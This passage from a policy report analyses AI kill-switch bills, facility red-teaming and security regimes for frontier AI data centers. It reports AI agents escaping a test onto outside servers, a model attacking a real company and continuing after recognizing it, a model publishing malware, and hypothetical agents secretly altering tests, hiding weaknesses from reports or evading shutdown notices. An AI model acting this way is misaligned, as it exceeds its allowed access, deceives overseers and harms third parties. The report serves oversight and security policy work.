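The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the breach that helped draw national attention to kill switches. Its definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke out during a test of their hacking ability. Tom's Hardware therefore concludes that an identical event apparently would not trigger the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast raises the same problem and adds that OpenAI had not released the model involved, while the bill covers systems offered to others.

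The bill's definitions allow a different reading. Red teaming must take place "in a controlled environment", and agents running commands on Hugging Face's servers had clearly left one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The model's unreleased status is probably a smaller obstacle. OpenAI sells other large models, and the definition of a covered system depends on what the system cost to develop, not on whether the company has released it. Congress could settle the main question by limiting the exclusion to behavior that stays inside the test environment.

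Even with that change, the government would probably have learned of the danger too late. On June 27, an alarm alerted OpenAI that agents had taken over an internal service. If that had counted as a covered incident, the company's report would have been due by July 12, one day after the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A report within 15 days can help officials investigate an incident, but they would need a warning within hours to use an emergency power.

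The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk has no general exclusion for testing, and section 8 covers unreleased models. The Secretary would have had difficulty showing that the risk was great enough, because the known damage from the breach was far short of a billion dollars. The Secretary would have had to find that agents capable of such a breach posed an impending risk of much greater harm. That was arguable by late July, but hard to show before the breach, when an order would have been most useful.

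The Act would provide one way to get an earlier warning. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. An assessor with access to OpenAI's alarms might have noticed the problem in June, though the company's own responders saw the alarm and did not think the test needed to stop.

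### A switch that only the company controls

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed a narrower law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require companies that sell advanced models in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let them decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected.

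Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could apply to AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as another reason for delay. He called the bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*. Paul's objection blocked the attempt to pass the bill quickly, but the Senate could still take it up through its ordinary process.

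A law can easily address Paul's worry about scope by setting thresholds like those in the House bills. A prescription checker built on a large model would not need its own switch if the model's developer had one, although the clinic would need a fallback. The more serious weakness is that Kennedy's approach does not address companies that have a working switch but refuse to use it.

On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to study kill switches as part of a guide to AI safety, according to The Indian Express. About two years earlier, he had vetoed a state bill that would have required them.

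### The British amendment

The British proposal comes closest to a standard for facilities. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it, including members of both main parties.

The amendment would let the Secretary of State, a government minister, order the shutdown of a data center or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Data center operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out such an order and hold regular emergency exercises. After an incident, they would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before restarting. Operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court.

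Regulating operators directly is practical partly because a developer may rent machines in a building that another company owns, and only the owner may be able to cut the power or the external network. The operator's staff also don't need to understand the model to disconnect it. However, a building can house many customers, so shutting it down might take a hospital's records offline along with the dangerous model. The equipment should be able to isolate one customer's machines, and the exercises should test that first.

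The government also has to give notice without alerting the system it wants to stop. An agent with access to an operator's email could read the warning and try to copy itself elsewhere. Operators could instead receive the notice by a separate phone line and cut off the external network first. A High Court challenge could then proceed while the model was contained.

The amendment is unlikely to pass without government support. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The quotation in the title expresses the objection that a switch in Britain would not stop superintelligent systems built in the United States.

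Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, argued that Britain isn't truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on threats within its borders. A shutdown power would be useful against a model running in a British data center, but it wouldn't stop one hosted abroad or protect British customers from another order like the one in June.

The table compares the three proposals that would let a government order a shutdown.

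| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of State |
| Who must obey | Large companies that sell frontier AI | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | Data center operators |
| What the order can stop | Use of a model; no mention of training | Release, internal use or training | An AI system or a whole data center |
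| When | After a covered incident | When catastrophic risk is present or impending | When there is a catastrophic risk |
| Required preparation | A working ability to shut down | No specific shutdown equipment | Installed equipment and regular exercises |
| Restart | No conditions set | Conditions stated in the order | After risk reduction and new monitoring |
| Court | Federal appeals court | Federal district court, after a final order | High Court |

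### The case for public authority

A company that shuts down its best model loses revenue immediately and may permanently lose customers to rivals, while outsiders bear much of the harm if the company keeps running the model. The people deciding may also have spent months working on the model and be inclined to believe the problem is minor. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff could have ended the tests but misjudged the danger.

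A government can also know things that a company doesn't. An intelligence agency might learn that a hostile state has gained access to a model, or see the same suspicious activity at several companies. The government could then order all of them to stop, so no company would lose business by stopping first.

Supporters also see a commercial benefit. In the press release from Lieu's office, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network compared kill switches to the brakes that allow cars to go fast and predicted that developers with good controls would win customers in riskier markets. Some in the industry are open to a requirement. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC in September that society might eventually want rules on kill switches, according to *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*.

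Beall's argument supports requiring a shutdown switch more than it supports giving the government control of it. A hospital might trust a model more if its developer could stop it safely, but less if a cabinet member could withdraw it without warning.

### Vague triggers, misuse and weak review

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in their Lawfare analysis, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, that it is dangerously unclear who would use shutdown switches, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The House bills answer the first two questions reasonably well, since each names an official and lists what that official can restrict. They are weaker on when a shutdown is justified.

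The Kill Switch Act's triggers are very broad. A coding agent that secretly alters a test so that its program appears to work has arguably hidden an action from a monitor and pursued a goal its developer did not intend. Neither trigger requires a minimum level of harm. Minor incidents like this could happen often, so the Secretary might nearly always have legal grounds for some order. The response would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would be the first to judge whether it was.

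*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes automatic shutdown systems at refineries and chemical plants, which stop a process when they detect hazardous conditions. AI has few measurements as clear as the pressure in a tank, but rules could still list specific events that trigger a shutdown, such as an agent gaining administrator access outside its assigned environment.

Broad powers also invite political misuse. A Secretary could threaten to shut down a company that had criticized the president, or protect a favored company by restricting its rival. The threat alone might be enough, since a shutdown of unknown length would put a company under great pressure to settle. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was far more likely to misuse the power than to stop a cyberattack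 with it. He also feared that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

Court review would do little to deter a short but abusive order. Under section 8, courts could review a provisional order before a final one only on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapsed after 45 days without a final order, the company might never get a ruling on whether the facts had justified it. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days in June, and a shutdown of that length could end without ordinary court review. The Kill Switch Act allows an earlier petition to a court but sets no deadline for a ruling.

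The sponsors' best reply is that the government has already shown it can force a shutdown without any of these procedures. Lieu says the bill would give the government "clear authority and process". That is a good argument for passing some law, but the Kill Switch Act would still let the government use export controls again. Section 8 would restrict that option and require written reasons for final orders. It would also require the Secretary to notify Congress within three days of any order, making it harder to pressure a company quietly.

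The text of the Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the timing doesn't support Reason's description of the bill as a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

A more serious problem is that an order to one developer may not stop an agent. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that the small program directing an agent can switch to another company's model if the first stops responding. Stopping such an agent might require orders to several US companies, and those orders would not bind a Chinese developer. Shutdown orders are much better suited to a dangerous model inside a known data center.

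Officials are unlikely to act quickly enough to stop an agent in its first hours, so the first pause has to come from the company. The government's power would be most useful after that, to keep a dangerous model offline and decide when it is safe to restart. A judge could review the evidence within a few days, because the model would already be contained and a short wait would cost money without reducing safety.

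## Red teaming the facility

Facility red teaming is meant to find unblocked routes to the model weights before a thief does. A thief needs only one such route, even at a site with guards, sealed racks, a bandwidth cap and a working kill switch.

In AI, "red teaming" more often means testing a model's answers, for example by trying to talk it into giving instructions for a weapon. Facility testers instead attack the buildings, networks, hardware and staff procedures around the model. The two overlap when a model has working credentials inside the facility. Testers may be able to trick the model into letting them in, so they should treat it as another insider.

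### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether someone could steal a model from its training campus. It puts a dummy weight file, a terabyte of random data, in the weight enclave, where its systems encrypt and monitor it like a real model. The testers succeed if they get a usable copy off the site. To test for sabotage, they also try to change a harmless marker file in the training system without anyone noticing.

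The company and the testers then agree on rules of engagement, which list what the testers may attack and what they may never do, such as threaten staff, interrupt cooling or copy real weights. A small control team at the company knows about the exercise and can stop it at any time. The company doesn't tell the guards and security analysts, because it wants to see how they behave on an ordinary day. If the guards are armed, the company should tell them about the physical part in advance and accept less realism, because a surprise break-in could get a tester shot.

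A red team needs permission from everyone who owns something it will attack. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county owned the building, and its sheriff disputed the state's authority to approve a break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. A similar dispute could arise if an AI developer that rents its data halls approved a test without the landlord's permission.

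Next, the testers collect what an outsider could learn about the site, its suppliers and its staff, and turn it into a few realistic scenarios. The list of 38 attacks in RAND's 2024 report is a good starting point. RAND included an attack only if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that were not public.

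The testers then try to get in through the network, the building, a supplier and the staff. If the outer defenses hold, the control team eventually lets the testers past them, because otherwise the testers would rarely reach the inner defenses. If each of four layers stopped 80 percent of attempts, only one attempt in 125 would reach the fourth.

Throughout the exercise, the control team records when each attack began, when someone noticed and when someone acted. The table shows invented results.

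| Route | How far the testers got | First alarm | First action by staff | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Research network, outside the enclave | After 40 minutes | After 3 hours | Send the alarm straight to on-call staff |
| Building | Inner vestibule | After 20 seconds | After 9 minutes | Add a guard post nearer the hall |
| Supplier | Management network | None | None | Restrict and log the supplier's access |
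| Staff | One employee's password | After 2 days | After 2 days | Require a physical key to log in |

The dummy file never left the site, but the testers still found serious problems. The supplier route was the worst, because it let them reach the network that controls the servers without anyone noticing. In the building, the sensors worked well, but the guards took almost twice as long to respond as the five minutes that SCIF rules allow for open storage.

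After the repairs, the testers try again. They should vary their methods, because staff may have fixed only the exact weakness in the report. They should also retry the attacks that failed the first time, since a repair in one place can open a gap in another.

### What an exercise adds to an audit

Auditors check that each control exists and works as described. A red-team exercise can reveal failures in how controls work together. Before the Hugging Face breach, for instance, an auditor could have approved OpenAI's monitoring tool, its on-call responders and its ability to end the tests. But the responders saw the alarm and let the tests continue. A realistic exercise might have exposed that weakness in judgment before the breach.

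Audits are still necessary because testers try only a few routes into a facility. A team that gets in through one door learns little about the others, while an auditor can check them all. Audits also cost less, and their results are easier to compare between sites.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical sites, and sketches three for AI. Only the strictest, which the government would enforce, includes independent government penetration testing. The other two rely on vulnerability scans and periodic audits by outside assessors, so a company could pass every check without anyone having tested its defenses by attempting a theft.

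### Why the testers may have to come from the government

RAND's 2024 report urged laboratories to hire outside red teams that can reasonably simulate the attackers they expect. A good commercial team can do this at SL3, where the attacker is a group of about ten professionals. But no company will pay for a test on the scale of the 1,000-person operations that SL5 assumes.

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that commercial testers cannot replicate the techniques of state attackers. He proposes that the government do the testing instead. The National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The testers would break into buildings, deceive staff and use zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker). They would start some tests with an employee's credentials.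 Companies would have to fix critical problems quickly.

The control team can sensibly save time by giving the testers an employee's badge and password, since a foreign intelligence service might spend years recruiting someone on the staff. The team can also assume that a supplier has already shipped a compromised component. These tests show how much damage a state could do once inside, but not how hard it would be to get in.

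Intelligence agencies keep some zero-days secret so they can spy on other countries. If the NSA uses one to test an AI company and the company fixes the flaw, the NSA may lose a valuable tool, so it has a reason to hold back its best methods. As a compromise, it could test whether the company would notice an intruder who had used a zero-day, without revealing the flaw. The CIA's role would also need legal limits, because US law bars it from internal security functions.

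Quarterly testing would also strain the supply of testers. Covering 20 campuses would take 80 exercises a year. If each needed ten testers for six weeks, the program would occupy about 110 people full-time, many with skills that the agencies want elsewhere. Annual exercises would occupy fewer than 30 people. An annual government exercise, with commercial tests in between, seems a more realistic requirement.

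Some companies may not want intelligence officers in their systems. A law could let the company's control team watch every step and bar the testers from keeping anything they find. Mitch and colleagues also suggest that the government give AI developers more access to its penetration testing on a voluntary basis. That could begin before Congress passes a law, and would give both sides practice.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

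The United States has run compulsory exercises at nuclear plants since 1991. In these "force-on-force" inspections, a mock assault team tries to reach and destroy enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. Each plant had one about every eight years until the September 11, 2001 attacks, and has had one every three years since, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

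The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how inspectors test a nuclear plant's security with a mock attack. They first walk the site, study where the guards will stand, and rehearse attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at the weakest points, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. During the mock attack, electronic equipment simulates weapons and explosives. A second guard force takes part in the exercise while the regular guards keep protecting the plant.

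In 2025 the NRC completed 33 exercises. It rated 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal. In the marginal exercise, the attackers "destroyed" some of their targets before the guards saved the reactor. Between 2018 and 2025, the NRC rated eight exercises ineffective, with never more than two in a year.

These numbers are encouraging but hard to interpret. All eight ineffective exercises led only to "Green" findings, the least serious of four grades, and the details are secret, so the public cannot judge why. The guards also know that an attack is coming, so the results reflect how well they fight more than how alert they usually are. Force-on-force exercises also find only some of the problems. Of the 61 security findings at nuclear plants in 2025, 41 came from cybersecurity inspections and five from force-on-force exercises.

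In April 2026 the commission decided that, after 2028, plant owners will run the exercises and the NRC will observe. Inspection time will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. The NRC will still choose the target. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that the scenarios will be more realistic because owners know their plants.

The NRC will also stop labeling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". Its staff argued that this would shift attention toward "overall readiness, continuous learning, and the correction of weaknesses", as quoted in ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. The argument has some merit, since plant operators who fear a bad grade have little reason to welcome a difficult scenario. But Congress and the public will lose the only simple measure of whether the defenses are improving. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by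 recording a plain fact, such as whether the dummy file left the site.

### Hacking tests at European banks

In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing banks' computer systems using current intelligence about who might attack a particular bank and how. National authorities could choose whether to adopt it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required such tests for the large banks and other financial companies that authorities select. The updated TIBER-EU explains how to carry them out.

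An outside company first researches the threats to a bank. A red team then attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a small control team at the bank knows about the test. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together so the defenders learn what they missed. The test is not graded pass or fail. The bank sends the authority a summary and a repair plan, and receives a certificate that other EU authorities accept.

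| | US nuclear plants, as tested in 2025 | European banks under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every three years | Normally at least every three years |
| Simulated attacker | Armed assault team | Hackers, chosen using current intelligence |
| Who designs the attack | The regulator, with military help | Specialist companies, with the authority overseeing |
| Do the defenders know? | Yes | Only the control team |
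| Length of the attack | Two short exercises | At least 12 weeks |
| Result | A rating | A repair plan and a certificate |
| What the public learns | Yearly totals | No results for individual banks |

The European design is better for testing defenses against weight theft, because a spy would rather spend months unnoticed in the network than fight the guards. Force-on-force exercises are useful for testing physical security, especially at campuses with their own response teams. A baseline for AI data centers could combine a long, secret simulated attack on the network with a shorter, announced one on the building.

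DORA also requires a bank to include the technology companies that support the functions under test. If a test for one bank might disrupt a supplier's other customers, several banks can test the supplier together. AI laboratories could do the same with the cloud companies and software vendors they share.

Nobody can say yet how well the compulsory version works, because the first three-year cycle runs until January 2028. Even then, outsiders will find it hard to judge, since the results are confidential.

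### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, Anthropic publicly disagreed with its testers at Cathedral about an intrusion. Cathedral, a months-old security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through outside software for sales, HR and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

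Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic program that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The startup argued in its report that if weaknesses in ordinary business software could compromise such an advanced organization, every US company should take notice. Cathedral said it had looked at as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. It reported its findings to Anthropic in early October and warned the software vendors, according to Inc. Russia.

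Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said the testers had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that staff cut off the access the same day. The company switched off the affected services until the vendors confirmed they had fixed the flaws. It found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

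Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security and of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that, according to a company representative, Cathedral had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to outside tools, so the 12-hour figure excludes those failed attempts.

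Both sides had a reason to slant their accounts. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing within hours of the disclosure. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and had recently won contracts with three federal agencies, so an alarming result was good advertising. Alex Stamos, security chief at another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings. He called them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside vendors better.

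The agents never reached a weight enclave, so the case provides almost no evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights. But it is relevant to the security of research ideas, since some may well appear in the kinds of Slack messages and meeting transcripts that the agents reached.

Suppliers are a weak point partly because there are so many of them. If a company uses 200 outside products and each has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious, usable flaw at any time, the chance that at least one does is about 87 percent. Security engineer Jacob Krell argued in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* that a company is only as secure as the weakest vendor it connects to. Companies can't make every vendor secure, but they can limit what each product can reach.

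The dispute over the rules is also a reason to authorize testers more strictly than bounty programs usually do. A bounty program invites many strangers to attack under general terms, and the company may not know who is inside its systems or what they have copied. In a compulsory exercise, testers should log every action where the control team can see it in real time, which would leave the two sides much less to argue about afterwards.

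TechRadar also quotes Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, who warned that a successful patch does not prove the route is closed. A vendor's confirmation of its own fix is weaker evidence than an independent retest.

### AI agents as testers

*Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic*, in Independent en Español, reports that several security researchers attributed the intrusion to a basic flaw in outside software, not a sophisticated AI attack. If they are right, the intrusion is a good argument for automated testing, because agents can check hundreds of products for ordinary mistakes, work that few companies would pay people to do every week.

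Frequent testing greatly shortens the time a flaw goes unnoticed. If a flaw is equally likely to appear at any time, one at a site tested every three years will last 18 months on average before the next test. With weekly tests, the average is three and a half days. This applies only to flaws that agents can find, which excludes those a tester would find by climbing a fence or talking their way past a guard.

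Agents can also find flaws in well-guarded systems. A US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems during tests with intelligence agencies (KIRO 7, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

An AI tester could attack the wrong target. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside company's misconfigured test environment had left a connection open. According to GovTech, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model obtained credentials, opened a database with several hundred rows of real data,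 and continued after recognizing that the system was real.

In another incident, Mythos 5 wrote malware for its test and uploaded it to a public download site. Fifteen systems downloaded the malware in about an hour.

An AI tester therefore needs more than written rules of engagement. The network should physically prevent it from reaching anything outside the agreed targets, its credentials should expire when the test ends, and a person should approve any step that touches real data. The company should confirm that these limits work before giving the tester its task, because both July failures depended on a connection that nobody had checked.

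A laboratory might use its own best model to test its site. If that model were misaligned, it would find weaknesses in the defenses and could leave some of them out of its report. Using a second model from another developer, and having people retest a sample of the systems reported as safe, would reduce this risk.

### What a clean result proves

A site can pass a few tests by luck. One that stops 80 percent of attacks will pass two exercises in a row 64 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that a site stops at least nine attacks in ten, a regulator would need to see 29 successes in a row. That would take 87 years at one exercise every three years, or a little over seven at Nevo's quarterly rate, and the site would change a great deal in that time.

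Even a long clean record is weak evidence that a facility could stop an attacker stronger than the testers. A regulator should therefore record the strength of the test along with the result, for example "stopped ten professionals who worked for three months and started with an employee's password" rather than just "passed". Failures are more informative, because a stronger attacker could also do whatever the testers did.

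### Keeping the findings secret

A red team's report is close to a set of instructions for breaking in. The Cathedral report circulated in the US government, and journalists read a draft, before the public heard of the intrusion. Cathedral withheld the vendors' names for security reasons, which limited the harm.

The NRC publishes aggregate results and sends Congress the details in a separate, nonpublic document. The Bank of England, which runs a similar testing program for British financial companies, publishes summaries of common weaknesses without naming the companies. An AI regulator could follow both examples. It could also read the full reports on site instead of collecting them, because an office with records of every frontier campus's weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies.

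When the findings are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has made the repairs. Publishing the number of serious findings still open after 90 days would put some pressure on companies without helping an attacker much.

### Who chooses the testers

A company that picks and pays its own testers may prefer ones who don't find much. A similar conflict of interest arose in 2004, when the American nuclear industry hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers for force-on-force exercises. Wackenhut was a security company that guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so it could end up testing its own guards.

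That same year, the Energy Department's inspector general reported on a 2003 exercise at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Two members of the guard force, which Wackenhut also ran, had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand. The inspector general called the results tainted and unreliable.

DORA restricts the choice of testers. The largest banks must use outside testers every time. Other companies may use their own staff with the authority's approval, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. The company that researches the threats must always be independent. The bank or company being tested still hires and pays these outsiders.

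The best evidence for going further comes from pollution control. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors the factories chose themselves. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

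The same arrangement could work for AI data centers. Companies would pay into a fund, and the regulator would assign the testers, change them regularly and send a second team to recheck some sites. Far fewer people can test a frontier campus than can audit pollution, so the same few teams would keep returning, and some testers would hope to work for the laboratories later. Rechecks by government teams would be the strongest safeguard against any leniency that resulted.

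## How a standard becomes binding

Assigning testers to AI data centers and paying them from a common fund would require a regulator with legal power over the sites, and the United States doesn't have one. Mitch and colleagues propose in detail how to create one, based on the seven existing regimes they studied for RAND.

### Lessons from seven regimes

The seven regimes protect chemical plants, nuclear plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment card data, classified information that contractors hold, and sensitive but unclassified defense information. The study also draws on FedRAMP, the approval program for cloud services. Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs a capable institution, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, companies tended to comply less.

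The history of the electricity grid shows why the institution needs legal authority. The industry group NERC ran voluntary standards for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. But legal authority is of little use without enough staff to enforce the rules. The health privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million organizations, and the office that enforces it was once down to 60 investigators, or more than 16,000 organizations each. An AI regulator would have an easier job, because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

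Requirements can prescribe a measure or set a result. A rule that every chemical site must have a fence makes little sense for a university laboratory on an open campus, where better locks on one building would do more. Rules that set a result are more flexible, but they demand more skill from the company and more judgment from the inspector. An AI baseline could use both kinds. For example, it could prohibit anyone from entering a weight enclave alone, and require bandwidth to be low enough that copying a model would take at least 90 days.

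The study's evidence is strongest on verification. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until auditors checked a sample in 2019. Some contractors lacked basics such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The health department also found unexpected problems when it began auditing organizations that had assessed themselves. Automated checks can fail too. Some scanners that certify payment card systems missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

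Regulators in these regimes seldom punish companies. They usually allow time to fix a problem and reserve fines or the loss of a license for serious or repeated violations. The health department also publishes a list of data breaches affecting more than 500 people, nicknamed the "wall of shame". Such publicity works best when it gives customers a reason to leave, but an AI company's customers may not care much if a foreign government has copied the model they use.

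Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which regimes produce the best security, so their cases are better evidence of how regimes fail than of which regime to copy.

### Four options for AI

The study sketches three binding regimes for AI and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation.

| Option | Who has to comply | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
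| Law enforced by a federal regulator | Developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments about regimes that don't exist yet.

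Under the first option, Congress would give the job to an institute in the Commerce Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would face regular audits and government penetration tests, and would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours. After a failed audit, a company might get 30 days to fix a critical problem and 90 days to fix a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million a day. The regulator could also halt training.

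To protect smaller companies, the study suggests capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. A company with $50 billion in revenue would then face at most $1 billion in fines, which could be less than the value of finishing a model before a rival does. The power to halt training would therefore matter more than the fines.

The law has the highest security rating, although its standards target only SL3 and SL4. Approval for federal use would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle secret data, but it rates lower because a developer can avoid the requirement by turning down the work. A sensible law could start at SL3 for every frontier developer and raise the level on a published schedule, so that companies know what to build for.

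### How the chemical program failed

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program failed twice, first because it was administered slowly and later because it expired. The Department of Homeland Security set up the program in 2007 and identified high-risk sites mainly by the amount of dangerous chemicals they held. Each of these sites had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, such as those for fences, access and cybersecurity.

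By the end of 2011, program staff had approved none of more than 4,000 plans, according to a congressman quoted in The Washington Times (2012). Republican staff on a Senate committee later found that the government had inspected almost none of the sites it considered at higher risk, as Insurance Journal (2014) reported.

The program eventually worked much better. Kelly Murray, who led chemical security at CISA, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023) that inspectors had been visiting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them. *Chemical Security* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives examples of such gaps, including intrusion alarms that nobody monitored and missing background checks.

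HSToday published a claim that the program had improved security at high-risk sites by nearly 60 percent on average. That figure is hard to assess. GAO found in 2018 that the department's method for measuring progress didn't account for the effect of security measures that inspectors had verified on site.

Private employers cannot search government security files. CFATS also solved this problem for the facilities it covered, but AI companies still face it. CISA continuously checked about 500,000 people against the terrorist watchlist for about $1 per person per year. Over the program's life, the checks identified more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism. Screening AI staff for links to foreign intelligence services would cost far more because it requires an investigation, not just a name check. Still, CFATS is a useful precedent for government vetting of private employees who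 do no government work.

The program's legal authority was temporary and ran out in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the Senate didn't take up the bill in time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul, who later objected to the AI Emergency Button Act, blocked the bill. He argued that the program burdened businesses and duplicated the work of other agencies.

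Paul was partly right about duplication. An earlier audit, GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021), found that at least 550 of 3,300 CFATS sites, or 16 percent, also came under other federal programs. This overlap was a good reason to combine the requirements for those sites, but a weak reason to drop the CFATS requirements at every site.

CISA can no longer require security plans or order a chemical site to fix a weakness. Its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that the program was still lapsed in November 2026. At the old rate, inspectors would have made about 6,400 visits by then and found security gaps on more than 2,100 of them.

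Nobody knows how much less secure the sites have become. CISA lost its authority to collect the data and has not studied the effects. GAO recommended a voluntary vetting program to replace part of what had ended, but the department disagreed.

An AI security law should therefore require regular reviews but stay in force until Congress repeals it. Companies need years to build an enclosed campus, and they have little reason to pay for one if the rule may lapse before the campus opens. Like CFATS, a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats has lapsed. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), it lapsed twice within about a year, and in September Congress extended it only into early December.

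### Five legal routes

The government could impose a baseline by passing a law, or by attaching conditions to something a company wants, such as a contract, chips or land. It could also designate AI data centers as critical infrastructure.

| Route | Facilities it reaches | Facilities that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Sites in the country above a threshold that Congress sets | Sites below the threshold; most sites abroad |
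| Procurement | Sites that serve federal agencies | Sites with no government work, and often the training campus |
| Export licenses | Foreign sites that buy controlled US chips | Domestic sites; foreign sites that use other chips |
| Leases of federal land | Sites on that land | Sites on private land |
| Critical-infrastructure designation | The whole sector, for planning and support | All of them, unless another law adds duties |

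Only a statute can bind a US company that wants nothing from the government. It can also put duties on both the developer and the owner of the building, which matters when a developer rents its data halls. But Congress has to pass it, and one senator can delay even a popular security bill.

Procurement is faster because agencies can change their contract terms without a new law. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* says NIST's draft guidance may enter contracts this way once it is final. The main weakness is that agencies often use frontier models through government-approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues point out that developers can then sell to the government without applying the full set of controls to their own development systems. The copy of the model weights that serves the agency is well protected, but a thief can target the original on the training campus. A contract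 could close this gap by requiring equal protection for every copy.

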